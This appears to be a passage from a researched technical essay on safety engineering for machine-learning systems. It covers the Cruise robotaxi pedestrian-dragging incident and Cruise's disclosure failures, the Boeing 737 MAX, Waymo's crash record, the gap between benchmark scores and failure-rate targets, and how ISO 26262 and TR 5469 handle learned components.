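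Cruise and its owner, General Motors, hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review what Cruise had told regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined the technical causes. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with the California Public Utilities Commission. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines their timelines.

The Cruise car more than doubled its speed while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, because a learned component correctly predicted that she would leave the lane before the car arrived. Almost five seconds before the car hit her, the software had also predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision. But it checked only whether either would get in the Cruise car's way, not whether they would hit each other. After the Nissan struck her, the software began to lose track of her.

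The pedestrian entered the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her. Exponent found that braking immediately would have avoided contact, but the car sent its braking command about half a second later. Few people could have reacted fast enough either. Exponent cites research in which most drivers take up to 1.5 seconds to respond to an obvious hazard straight ahead. But a careful driver might well have slowed earlier, on seeing her stranded in the next lane. Koopman uses this to criticise the common argument that better sensors and faster reactions will make automated cars safer. The Cruise car had both, but it did not use the information that someone was stranded in the next lane.

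The car hit her at 18.6 mph and stopped within two seconds. About a twentieth of a second later, it began to pull over, dragging her some 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. It had misidentified the impact as a side collision. According to Carrier Management (2024), Exponent's analysis found that the car also failed to detect where she was and misjudged its own location. A camera showed her legs throughout. The car finally stopped because its software treated a wheel slipping against her as a fault in the vehicle's motion. Otherwise, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

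Exponent found no hardware or software failure. In car safety terms, the crash involved functional insufficiencies, which are limitations that make a system dangerous although nothing in it has broken. The pullover was a safety feature meant to reach a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop out of the way of traffic. Cruise had received heavy criticism for cars that blocked streets and emergency vehicles, and Koopman suggests that this may have encouraged a design in which the car moved before requesting help. He argues that a car should not move after hitting someone until its operator knows where everyone is.

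Cruise's remote assistance contractors in Arizona connected to the car while it was still moving. One recalled seeing the pedestrian thrown onto the hood, and another saw that the car was already pulling over. Yet Cruise first classified the event as a minor collision. A bystander called the emergency services, but nobody at the company seems to have done so. Cruise had a written plan for serious incidents, but one employee told the lawyers that staff abandoned it because it was "too manually intensive". Senior managers concentrated on correcting news stories that blamed Cruise for the first impact.

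By the morning of 3 October, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. Nobody from Cruise mentioned it in the first meetings with the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, and the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Cruise's representatives planned to play the full video and let it "speak for itself", but a poor internet connection probably prevented officials from seeing it clearly. Journalists saw a version without the dragging. Cruise also left it out of its first two written reports to NHTSA.

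Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found no proof that Cruise meant to mislead them. The lawyers interviewed no regulators, and their assignment did not cover the safety of the cars. Smith (2024), a law professor who specialises in automated driving, noted that GM was also a client and that the report does not cover GM's internal discussions. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible. Federal prosecutors later reached a harsher conclusion, and in November 2024 Cruise admitted providing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

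The consequences for the company were much larger than the fine. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, and Cruise recalled 950 cars the next month. The chief executive resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine other executives and cut 24 percent of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

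Little of this second failure had to do with machine learning, since any company could hide an accident in the same way. But it shows what can happen when a company loses the habits set out in INSAG-4, the nuclear industry's guide. Contractors who had seen the dragging had no reliable way to tell the people in charge, and Cruise kept the rest of its fleet running while it investigated. The chief executive called the crash an "extremely rare event" and an "edge case". It was Cruise's first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles, but a low average rate did not justify keeping the other cars running when they might all drag the next person they hit.

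### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Unlike the two car companies, Boeing had decades of experience, a formal hazard assessment and a regulator that had to approve the aircraft before anyone could fly in it. Even so, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed less than five months later, killing 157. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists production pressure, faulty assumptions, concealment and conflicts of interest among the main themes of the resulting congressional investigation.

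The technical problem began with a program called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled in some conditions, and MCAS compensated by pushing the nose down. It relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On both flights, that sensor gave a false reading, so MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. MCAS contained no learned component and did what its designers had specified.

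Boeing's safety assessment had considered an accidental activation of MCAS. Its analysts assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and counter it within about four seconds, so they rated the failure as less than catastrophic. That rating made it easier to accept a single sensor. But one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the result catastrophic. Airline pilots were in a worse position, because Boeing had removed MCAS from their manual, most of them did not know it existed, and they faced several alarms at once.

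Borg and colleagues made the same kind of judgement about SMIRK when they rated a missed pedestrian as highly controllable because the driver can still brake. Such ratings are a normal part of safety engineering, but following a standard does not make them correct. Uber had made a similar assumption with far less analysis. Both Boeing and Uber already had evidence that people might not react in time. Boeing had a simulator result, and Uber had a list of operators caught using their phones.

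Boeing had commercial reasons not to revisit the assumption. Airbus was selling a more efficient rival, the A320neo, and Boeing promised airlines that their existing 737 pilots would not need simulator training for the MAX. Its contract with Southwest Airlines included a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the pilots did need that training. Describing MCAS as a new function could have jeopardized the promise. Boeing also let MCAS move the tail surface about four times as far as in the original design, and some of the officials evaluating the aircraft did not know about the change.

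The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees who acted on its behalf. The manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best, but these employees were judging their own employer's work. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 percent of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure. The FAA also certified the MAX as a change to an existing design. According to *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020), the congressional committee's preliminary findings, it was the 12th derivative of the 737. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed MCAS. The FAA still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on a repair.

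The committee's final report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), blames both Boeing and the FAA. The Democratic majority's staff wrote it (WHYY, *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*), so it is a political document as well as an investigation. Its central conclusion is still hard to dismiss, because much of it rests on Boeing's own records. Levin (2020), in *Boeing crashes were the "horrific culmination" of multiple mistakes, House report says*, quotes the committee as rejecting any "singular failure" as the explanation. Boeing had all the parts of a safety process, but commercial interests influenced its assumptions and weakened the people who should have challenged them.

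### Waymo's operating record

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, relies heavily on machine learning but has also adopted much of the language of safety engineering. In 2023 it published its approach to building a safety case. The company divides hazards into those from the car's hardware and software architecture, those from how it drives, and those that arise in daily operation, such as a stranded car. It sets criteria for each group, reviews the evidence before a release and keeps collecting evidence afterwards. The publication explains the structure of the argument, but outsiders cannot check most of the evidence.

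US companies must report crashes of automated cars to NHTSA, which lets outsiders check more of the crash record. Waymo's researchers compared 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025, with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. They found 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85 percent fewer with a suspected serious injury or worse. Because serious crashes are rare, the second figure had a wide 95 percent confidence interval, from 39 to 99 percent. Waymo later extended its public count to 127 million miles, up to September 2025, and reported 91 percent fewer serious-injury crashes.

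These numbers are impressive, and statistical noise is very unlikely to explain them. The main objections are to the benchmark. Waymo chose it and did the calculations, although it published the method and data. Human drivers often fail to report minor crashes, so the comparison for minor injuries depends on an estimate of how many go unreported. Koopman's objection about drunk drivers and old cars applies here too, and a benchmark of sober drivers in new cars would probably shrink the advantage. Deaths are still difficult to compare. At the US average of roughly 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about 1.6 deaths in 127 million miles, so one death more or less would change the result greatly.

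Waymo's recalls show that averages can hide failures in particular situations. In December 2023, two of its cars hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup at an odd angle, and both cars had the same software, so they made the same wrong prediction about where it would go. Waymo recalled the software in February 2024. It issued further recalls after a car hit a telephone pole and after a series of low-speed collisions with gates and chains. In December 2025 it recalled more than 3,000 vehicles because they might drive past stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, had reported repeated violations, including some after Waymo changed the software.

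A recall of this kind is usually a software update, and it can show that a company finds and fixes its problems. But in Austin, the school district's cameras caught the violations. Driving past a stopped school bus rarely injures anyone, so it hardly affects the crash rate, but it puts children at risk and breaks one of the clearest rules on the road. Waymo's record therefore supports the claim that its cars crash less often than human drivers where they operate, but it is much weaker evidence that its developers have found the important hazards.

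### Culture as an explanation

Boeing doesn't fit a ranking of these cases that puts careless newcomers at the bottom and a careful one at the top, and the other cases support that ranking less than they seem to.

Investigators looked closely at Uber because someone had died. When the NTSB finished its report, 62 developers had permits to test automated cars in California, and only 16 manufacturers and developers had submitted a voluntary safety report to the federal government. If 40 of the 62 had lacked a dedicated safety manager, as Uber did, and one of those 40 had had a fatal crash, the other 39 would have had the same weakness and no death. To tell whether a safety manager makes a difference, a researcher would need to compare crash rates for companies with and without one, but nobody has such a comparison. The rates would have to be adjusted for how far and where the cars drove, because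 a company that tests two cars in an empty car park will probably never kill anyone, whatever its culture.

The Boeing 737 MAX failure should also be compared with the record of other aircraft. Fatal accidents are extremely rare in the industry, and few of the aircraft that went through similar processes crashed because of a bad hazard assessment. The MAX shows that an established process can fail badly, but it is almost no evidence of how often that happens.

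Hindsight is another problem, because people who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was. Removing the second operator from Uber's cars looks reckless now, but without a crash it might have looked like an efficiency gain. The best protection is to give more weight to evidence that existed before the accident and pointed to the same hazard. Boeing's ten-second simulator result clearly qualifies, as does Uber's training for jaywalkers. The failure to drug-test Uber's operator does not, because the NTSB found no evidence that impairment played any part.

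Investigators nevertheless used that failure as evidence of Uber's safety culture. This is reasonable as a description of the company, but it makes it harder to treat culture as a cause. An investigator who infers a bad culture from bad practices may then use the culture to explain those same practices. Without separate evidence of the culture, such as a staff survey from before the accident, the explanation adds little to the list of practices.

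The accidents support claims about particular decisions better than claims about culture, because someone can test what would have happened if a decision had been different. Volvo and Thatcham did this for Uber's decision to switch off emergency braking, but no one can test how the Tempe crash would have gone under a different company culture. The strongest lesson from the accidents is therefore about decisions that both kinds of company made. Uber and Boeing each relied on a person to step in when a system failed, had evidence that the person might not manage it, and lacked an independent reviewer with enough power to make them act on that evidence.

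## Why can a test score not stand in for a safety target?

Learned components certainly fall far short of what safety engineers need, but the difference between a benchmark score and a safety target does not measure the shortfall. People tend to compare the two because both are numbers, as the National Academies do in the summary of their report. The best image classifier they cite labels 97.0 percent of ImageNet images correctly, while a safety-critical system commonly has to meet an error rate of 10⁻⁹, which would be 99.9999999 percent if written as an accuracy.

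### Errors per image, failures per hour

The 97.0 percent is the share of images for which EfficientNet, a classifier that Google researchers published in 2019, had the correct label among its five best guesses. Its first guess was right for only about 84 percent. The score also treats all errors alike, so confusing two breeds of terrier lowers it as much as failing to recognise a school bus.

The National Academies give no unit for the 10⁻⁹ in their summary. In their first chapter, they connect it with the software part of IEC 61508 and write the matching accuracy with one nine too many. In IEC 61508, 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour is the lower limit of the SIL 4 band for functions that work continuously. A function with five dangerous failures in a billion hours would still be within that band, so even SIL 4, the highest level, does not require 10⁻⁹.

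The figure is better known from aviation, where the requirement for civil airliners is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour of operation. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) calls this probably the most frequently quoted requirement of its kind. The requirement excluded software faults. Littlewood and Strigini do not think the number is absurdly strict, because in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, it allows about a one in ten chance that a given system fails catastrophically at least once, and each aircraft has many such systems.

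So the comparison sets one component's errors per image against a whole function's failures per hour. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA give a formula for converting between the two in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If a program gives a wrong output with probability *p* on each input and receives *K* inputs an hour, the chance of at least one wrong output in *t* hours is

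*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*Kt*) ≈ 1 − e^(−*Ktp*)

Their example is a flight computer whose probability of failure on a ten-hour flight must be at most 10⁻⁹. At ten inputs a second, it processes 360,000 inputs, so the probability of error on each input, *p*, can be no more than 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵, or one error in about 360 trillion inputs.

By this calculation, image recognition is much further from the target than the National Academies suggested. A detector that processes ten images a second and is wrong on 3 percent of them makes more than 1,000 errors an hour. But the formula counts every wrong output as a failure of the whole system. That may be sensible for a flight computer, but a pedestrian detector normally processes many images of the same person.

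### Thirty looks at one pedestrian

Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 3 percent of images and processes 30 images while the car approaches. If one detection is enough to make the car brake, the system fails only when the detector misses the pedestrian in all 30.

Two detectors that each miss 3 percent of the time have the same test score, but their chances of missing a pedestrian 30 times in a row can be very different. If the misses are independent, the chance is 0.03³⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶. If they are fully correlated, so that the detector detects a given pedestrian either every time or never, the chance is 3 percent.

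The hazard rate is this chance multiplied by how often a car has a pedestrian in its path. If a pedestrian is in the path once in 1,000 hours, the correlated detector fails 3 × 10⁻⁵ times an hour, which is too often even for SIL 1. The independent detector fails 2 × 10⁻⁴⁹ times an hour, which is not a believable hazard rate for the car because other parts, such as a brake hose, would fail long before the detector did.

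Real detectors are somewhere in between. A simple model assumes that a fraction *q* of pedestrians are invisible to the detector, and that it misses the others independently, with probability *p* for each image:

chance of missing all 30 = *q* + (1 − *q*) *p*³⁰ ≈ *q*

If one pedestrian in 1,000 is undetectable in every image, the detector will miss one in 1,000 over a whole approach, and a faster camera that takes 300 images instead of 30 will not improve that rate. A miss rate of 3 percent per image is compatible with any *q*, the share of pedestrians missed in every image, from zero to 3 percent. To measure *q*, developers have to score whole approaches.

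The requirements for SMIRK, the braking demonstrator, go some way towards this. In 99 percent of five-image sequences, its detector must miss the pedestrian no more than once. A detector that misses 3 percent of images independently meets this requirement, because 99.2 percent of its sequences contain at most one miss. A detector that misses the same 3 percent in long unbroken runs fails it, because it misses all five images in about 3 percent of sequences. But five images at ten a second cover only half a second, so the requirement cannot distinguish a short lapse from a pedestrian the detector never sees.

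Errors across the 30 images are likely to be strongly correlated, because the pedestrian wears the same coat in all of them, the light hardly changes, and the same model processes each one. Errors can also be correlated between cars, as when two Waymo robotaxis hit the same towed pickup.

Older evidence from ordinary software supports the same conclusion. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who obtained 27 separately written versions of one program and ran them on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 0.07 percent of inputs, but versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain how this can happen even if the programmers never influence each other. Some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one version fail is probably a hard one, and other versions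 are more likely to fail on it too. The same reasoning applies even more strongly to 30 images of one pedestrian, because a single model classifies them all.

Testing cannot easily rule out such correlation. Butler and Finelli imagine two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, both would fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. Suppose they actually do so once in 10 million hours. An engineer who ran them for 100 years would probably see no joint failure and could conclude that the programs were independent. The engineer's estimate of the joint failure rate would then be too low by a factor of about 1,000.

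### What an average leaves out

Scoring whole approaches instead of images would fix the unit, but the score would still be an average. Averages are also what machine learning algorithms optimise. The theory behind most of them, called empirical risk minimisation, starts from a quantity that nobody can compute:

*R*(*h*) = E[*L*(*h*(*X*), *Y*)] = ∫∫ *L*(*h*(*x*), *y*) *f*(*x*, *y*) d*y* d*x*

Here *x* is an input such as an image, *y* is the correct answer, *h* is the model, *L* is the loss function and *f* describes how likely each combination of input and answer is in the world. *R*(*h*) is therefore the model's expected loss over everything it could meet. Machine learning researchers call this the "risk", although no one need come to any harm. Because they do not know *f*, they collect *m* examples and minimise the average loss on those:

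*R*ₑₘₚ(*h*) = (1/*m*) Σ *L*(*h*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ)

If the examples come from the same distribution as the data the model will receive in use, this average approaches the expected loss as *m* grows. A test score on held-out data is the same kind of average and depends on the same condition.

*Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) defines safety as minimising both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of harmful events. An unwanted outcome counts as a harm only if its severity for people exceeds some threshold. Risk is the expected severity of harm when the probabilities are known. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance of those probabilities, which could be learned in principle but perhaps not in practice. Varshney concludes that minimising average loss addresses risk but not epistemic uncertainty.

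The loss function *L* normally compares only the model's answer with the correct one, so it does not fully account for risk. A missed pedestrian counts the same at 8 metres as at 80. Developers can fix this by making the loss depend on the situation, with a heavier penalty for misses at close range. In *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) point out that this is difficult for machines such as cars and surgical robots, which have so many possible outcomes that nobody can list them all, let alone assign a loss to each.

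Varshney's other objections would apply even with a perfect loss function. The examples may come from a different distribution from the one the model meets in use, and developers may be unable to tell how the two differ. Even if the distribution is right, its rare regions may contain no examples. The model still gives answers there, but they depend entirely on which patterns its design favours. The argument from large numbers also fails when a model is used only a few times. A doctor who uses a diagnostic model on a handful of patients may see far worse results than the expected loss suggests, even if the model does well on average over millions of patients.

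He contrasts such cases with a web portal that chooses which news story to put at the top of the page. The portal has billions of past clicks, can try unusual choices on real users, and does no harm if a choice is bad. Minimising the average is right for that portal, and the machine learning habits described earlier developed around similar products.

Varshney keeps his distinction while acknowledging that some decision theorists would reject it because they hold that probabilities can express every kind of uncertainty. The dispute makes little difference for a test score, because an engineer can assign a probability to the data having left out something important but cannot calculate that probability from the same data.

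An average can hide poor performance on a rare group, as it did with the wheelchair users in the earlier example. The effect is worse when misses are correlated. In the invented example below, one approach in 100 involves a pedestrian in dark clothing on an unlit road. Each approach again gives the detector 30 images, and its misses are independent within each row.

| Kind of approach | Share of approaches | Images missed, old detector | Images missed, new detector | Pedestrians never seen per million approaches, old | Pedestrians never seen per million approaches, new |
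|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 3% | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| Dark clothing, unlit road | 1% | 3% | 90% | 0 | 424 |
| All | 100% | 3% | 1.9% | 0 | 424 |

The new detector makes over a third fewer errors, so a developer who looked only at the image scores in the bottom row would release it. In every million approaches, the new detector would miss 424 people whom the old one would have detected. The calculation for the second row is 0.9³⁰ (about 4.2 percent) multiplied by the 10,000 approaches of that kind.

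A developer could catch this by reporting each row separately. The National Academies recommend research on metrics for particular operating scenarios and tasks, because general performance metrics are usually not sufficient for evaluating safety. But separate reporting works only for the rows that someone thought to include. If nobody had labelled the images by clothing and lighting, the table would have had a single row, and the new detector would have looked better.

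### How long would a test have to run?

A more direct approach is to drive the whole system on real roads and count its dangerous failures. This measures the right quantity in the same unit as the safety target, whatever the correlations are, but it takes a long time.

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of *λ* per hour. The chance that it runs for *T* hours without failing is e^(−*λT*). After *T* hours without a failure, engineers can look for the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with what they saw. The usual 95 percent bound is the rate at which such a clean run would have had only a 5 percent chance:

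e^(−*λT*) = 0.05, so *λ* = ln 20 / *T* ≈ 3 / *T*

To show that a system fails less than once in 10⁸ hours, the upper limit of SIL 4, engineers need about 3 × 10⁸ hours, or about 34,000 years, of operation without a failure. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day, would need a little over eight years to accumulate those hours. One failure during that time would raise the requirement to about 4.7 × 10⁸ hours.

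Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion for aircraft computers, where demonstrating a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour takes more than 10⁸ hours of testing. In their earlier example of a flight computer with a stricter target, ten copies would have to run for about 114,000 years before the first expected failure. They add that fault-tolerant computers were so expensive that testers could rarely afford more than ten.

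Littlewood and Strigini approached the problem from the other side and asked what a clean test should do to someone's beliefs. If an observer starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for *T* hours without failing, the chance that it runs for another *t* hours is

*T* / (*T* + *t*)

When *t* equals *T*, this is one half, so a thousand hours without failure justify an even bet on another thousand. To make an even bet on a million hours after testing for a thousand, the observer would have to have expected close to a million failure-free hours before the test began. That belief may be justified, but the evidence for it has to come from outside the test.

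Fixing faults as they appear does not close the gap. Littlewood and Strigini followed the debugging of a command and control system from its 40th failure to its 130th. Total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testing tends to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, so the remaining ones are rare and take longer to find. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A developer who collects images of a detector's failures and retrains it can expect a similar pattern, with large gains at first and small ones later.

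Each repair also weakens the earlier evidence, because it may introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to gain high confidence in a repair except by running the program for a long time afterwards. In conventional software, an engineer may be able to show that a change affects only a few lines, but retraining can change every parameter in a network. If the fleet of 100,000 cars received a retrained detector every month and engineers counted only the hours since the last release, they would have about three million hours per release. Even if the detector improved each time, a month without failures would support no claim stronger than 10⁻⁶ per hour for that version.

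Simulation can produce test hours much faster than driving. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, their twenty-year retrospective, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agree that cheap computers had made very long tests feasible. The doubt then shifts to the test equipment, especially the program that decides whether each answer was right. If the system uses a camera, the simulated images are also in doubt. A billion simulated hours provide little evidence about performance in real rain if the simulator renders rain badly.

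Testing can still demonstrate more modest levels of reliability. The same arithmetic works for functions that act only on demand, where *n* successful demands give a bound of about 3/*n* on the probability of failure per demand. The gas tank vent in the first section is allowed to fail on one demand in 500, so 1,500 successful trials would be enough. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Littlewood and Strigini also object to readers who credit them with a fixed limit, often 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ failures per demand. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone is willing to pay for.

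The trials have to resemble real use, with each kind of situation appearing about as often as it does in practice. Even if the developers had drawn SMIRK's 25 driving scenarios at random and the system passed them all, the results would support only the claim that its failure rate is below about 11 percent. The developers actually chose the scenarios for coverage, which is a sensible way to look for faults, but scenarios chosen this way cannot be used to estimate a failure rate.

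According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at SIL 4, though another part of the standard acknowledges that very high reliability is difficult to demonstrate that way. In practice, the standard relies on good development methods. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini found it "astonishing" that its users still could not agree on what failure rate they could claim from using those methods. Meanwhile, the protection system of a reactor planned for Britain had a target of at most one failure per billion demands, a hundred times stricter than the figure for Sizewell B two decades earlier.

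### How airliners reached a billion hours

Airliners are extremely reliable, but no manufacturer flies one for three billion hours before selling it. John Downer, who studies science and technology at the University of Bristol, argues that nobody knew in advance that airliners would be this reliable, at least not from tests.

The FAA, the US aviation regulator, accepts each safety-critical element of an airliner only if it fails no more than once in a billion hours. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) explains that engineers reach this figure mostly by calculation. If a part has a one in 10,000 chance of failing in some period and the aircraft has two of them, engineers multiply to get a one in 100 million chance that both fail, without further testing. The same multiplication gave 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶ for the pedestrian, and it assumes independence in both cases.

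In June 1982, a British Airways 747 flew through volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean and lost all four engines. Each engine was very reliable, but the ash reached all of them at once. The industry had considered losing all four so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault. The engines restarted once the aircraft dropped below the cloud.

Airliners have nevertheless achieved the figure in service. In *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer writes that the accident record implies critical systems average more than a billion hours between failures. He attributes this to decades of learning from experience. Manufacturers kept to a stable basic design, investigated failures and near misses at great expense, and delayed or gave up attractive new materials and technologies. They achieved part of this reliability through tests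 and calculations, and the rest by learning from the failures that still occurred. In *Rational Accidents*, he treats jetliners as an exception among dangerous technologies, which in theory should not be able to reach such reliability.

Downer's explanation is hard to test, because there is only one airliner industry and nobody can rerun its history with less cautious designs. His narrower claim, that the figures did not come from testing, is much more secure, because it follows from the arithmetic. Littlewood and Strigini also described the aviation software standard of the time in similar terms. In their deliberately blunt paraphrase, the standard required a very low failure probability, acknowledged that nobody could prove it, and had the software certified by some other, insufficient method.

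Downer does not discuss learned components in these works, but his account affects both sides of the argument about them. A regulator who demanded proof before release that a detector fails less than once in a billion hours would be asking for something that aircraft makers never supplied. Companies could not honestly provide that proof, but they could calculate the required figure by multiplying small failure probabilities and assuming the failures are independent. The regulator would then be worse off than with a modest, measured figure.

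Developers of learned components cannot simply claim the same leniency, however. Aircraft makers could rely on stable designs and long service records instead of proof, but a network that changes every month has neither. Downer notes that aviation regulators scrutinise new designs far more closely than modified ones, yet could never define exactly what counts as a "light modification". This is even harder to define for a retrained network, because the model may have stopped detecting people in dark clothing even though its code is identical and its average score almost the same.

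Cars may also not need the aviation figure. The US average of 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles comes to about 4 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour at 30 mph. A target of 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour would be nearly 400 times stricter. Showing with 95 percent confidence that an automated fleet is no deadlier than the average driver would take about 240 million miles without a death. A large fleet can drive that far, but it has to be on the road to do so, and the public bears the risk before anyone knows how large it is. Littlewood and Strigini suggested that society could set looser requirements for some systems early in their working lives. In their 2011 article, they describe this as a political decision about acceptable risk, which engineers should not disguise by stretching the technical evidence.

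The most defensible target for a learned component is one that its developers can measure. For example, to show that a detector completely misses fewer than one pedestrian in 1,000, they need about 3,000 representative approaches without such a miss. If the braking function has to do better than that, other parts of the system must provide the improvement, and someone has to show that those parts do not fail on the same pedestrians.

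## Which assumptions of the safety standards does machine learning break, and how have the standards responded?

A detector can meet its measured target and still fail a safety assessment, because the standards also require engineers to specify software, trace it to its requirements, inspect it and control every change to it. The people who drew up these rules had hand-written code in mind.

In January 2024, ISO and IEC published TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety functions. India adopted it unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). According to the report, mature functional safety standards do not cover AI, and some forbid it. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, for example, advises against "artificial intelligence – fault correction" at SIL 2 and above. That entry concerns programs that correct faults in a running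 system, so it does not directly rule out a learned pedestrian detector, for which the ordinary software requirements are a bigger obstacle.

### Five assumptions about software

On the left arm of the V-model, engineers break each requirement down until a programmer can implement it, and they check each step against the one above. This works only if the written specification is complete. The top requirement for SMIRK, the braking demonstrator, is to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent, but it is hard to write down what a pedestrian looks like. TR 5469 gives the example of a person in a wheelchair. A definition that includes wheelchairs may still leave out a child on a sledge, though any driver would recognise both. Developers replace the missing definition with a training set, which contains examples but no rules. SMIRK's training images show only adults, so they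 don't establish whether a child counts as a pedestrian.

Some detection tasks are easier to specify. Standards for industrial safety sensors define detecting a person by measurements, such as how many pixels must return a value within a tolerance. Engineers can test a sensor against that definition whatever software it uses. Such a definition is enough for a machine that should stop for anything in its way. But SMIRK must not brake for a traffic cone, so it has to distinguish people from other objects.

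The standards also call for traceability in both directions. An assessor should be able to find the code that implements a given requirement, and the requirement that explains a given piece of code. In hand-written braking software, the rule that an object must be less than four seconds away might take up three lines, which an assessor can read. SMIRK's detector has millions of parameters, and engineers cannot trace a requirement, such as the rule for wheelchair users, to a particular part of the network, although they can trace it to the training images and tests that cover it.

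Inspection depends on readable logic. Reviewers read safety software line by line, and testers measure how much of it their tests have run. Branch coverage, for example, is the share of decision outcomes in the code that at least one test has triggered. If the code checks whether an object is closer than 50 metres, full branch coverage requires a test where it is and a test where it isn't. This helps because the branches of a conventional program partly match the situations it has to handle, so an untested branch often means an untested situation. A neural network typically has no such branches. It applies the same multiplications and additions to every image, so one picture of an empty road can run nearly all the code without testing whether the network recognises people.

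Engineers also try to keep the countermeasures for different hazards separate, so that they can test each one alone. They cannot do this inside a neural network. If a detector misses wheelchair users, a developer adds pictures of them and retrains it, but training adjusts all the parameters together. The new pictures may change how the detector responds to people pushing prams, and a test on wheelchair users would not reveal that change. The problem is worse in end-to-end learning, where developers train one network to turn camera images directly into steering or braking commands, so the car has no separate pedestrian detector to test.

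The last assumption is that a design stays fixed after approval unless someone deliberately changes it. A network that kept learning in the car would gradually move away from the behaviour engineers had tested. Freezing the network prevents this, but its surroundings can still change. TR 5469 distinguishes between data drift, a form of distribution shift in which the inputs change, and concept drift, in which the right answer for an input changes. For example, a network that learned when to brake in a car with new tyres may brake too late once the tyres wear, because the car needs more distance to stop even though the camera images look the same.

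### Early studies of ISO 26262

Researchers had analyzed many of these conflicts years before the standards committees published anything on them. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) examined the first edition of the automotive standard and found five areas of conflict: hazard identification, fault analysis, the use of training sets in place of specifications, end-to-end learning, and the software techniques the standard prescribes.

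ISO 26262 covers only hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour. In 2017, Salay and colleagues pointed out that a driver may stop paying attention because an assistance system seems cleverer than it is, or may lose the skill needed to take over. Either can cause a crash even if the system works as intended, so they recommended broadening the definition of hazard to include such interactions between driver and system. The safety driver's inattention was central to the Uber crash in Tempe the following year.

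Their conclusion about faults is less convincing. They accepted that machine learning has its own faults, such as a bad training set, but argued that these can only raise the rate of wrong outputs. Because most software failures are also wrong outputs, they thought the existing failure analysis was sufficient. But an error rate does not show whether all of a detector's misses involve the same pedestrian, so failure analysis must also cover which errors occur together.

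The largest part of the study was a check of the standard's software techniques. ISO 26262 listed 75 of them, of which 34 applied to individual software units and the rest to the architecture that connects them. Salay and colleagues assumed that developers would use machine learning only inside units, and sorted the 34 by whether they still worked:

- Some applied unchanged. Testers can try extreme inputs or guess likely errors without knowing how a component works inside. They can also inject faults into a network by breaking its connections or changing its parameters at random.
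- Others needed adapting. In a walk-through, for example, reviewers go through the code together, which they cannot usefully do with millions of numbers.
- About 40 percent, or roughly 14 techniques, did not apply at all. One was a rule against using the same variable name for more than one thing.

The share is only a rough measure of the conflict, because a rule about variable names counts as much as a major test method. That rule exists to help people understand a program and find its bugs. A network has no variable names, but it is much harder to understand than the program the rule was meant for. Salay and colleagues therefore suggested that the standard state the purpose of each technique and let developers choose a mature method that serves it. This would make the standard less dependent on one style of programming. It would also make compliance harder to assess, because a simple tool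 can check variable names, but deciding whether a network is clear enough takes judgement.

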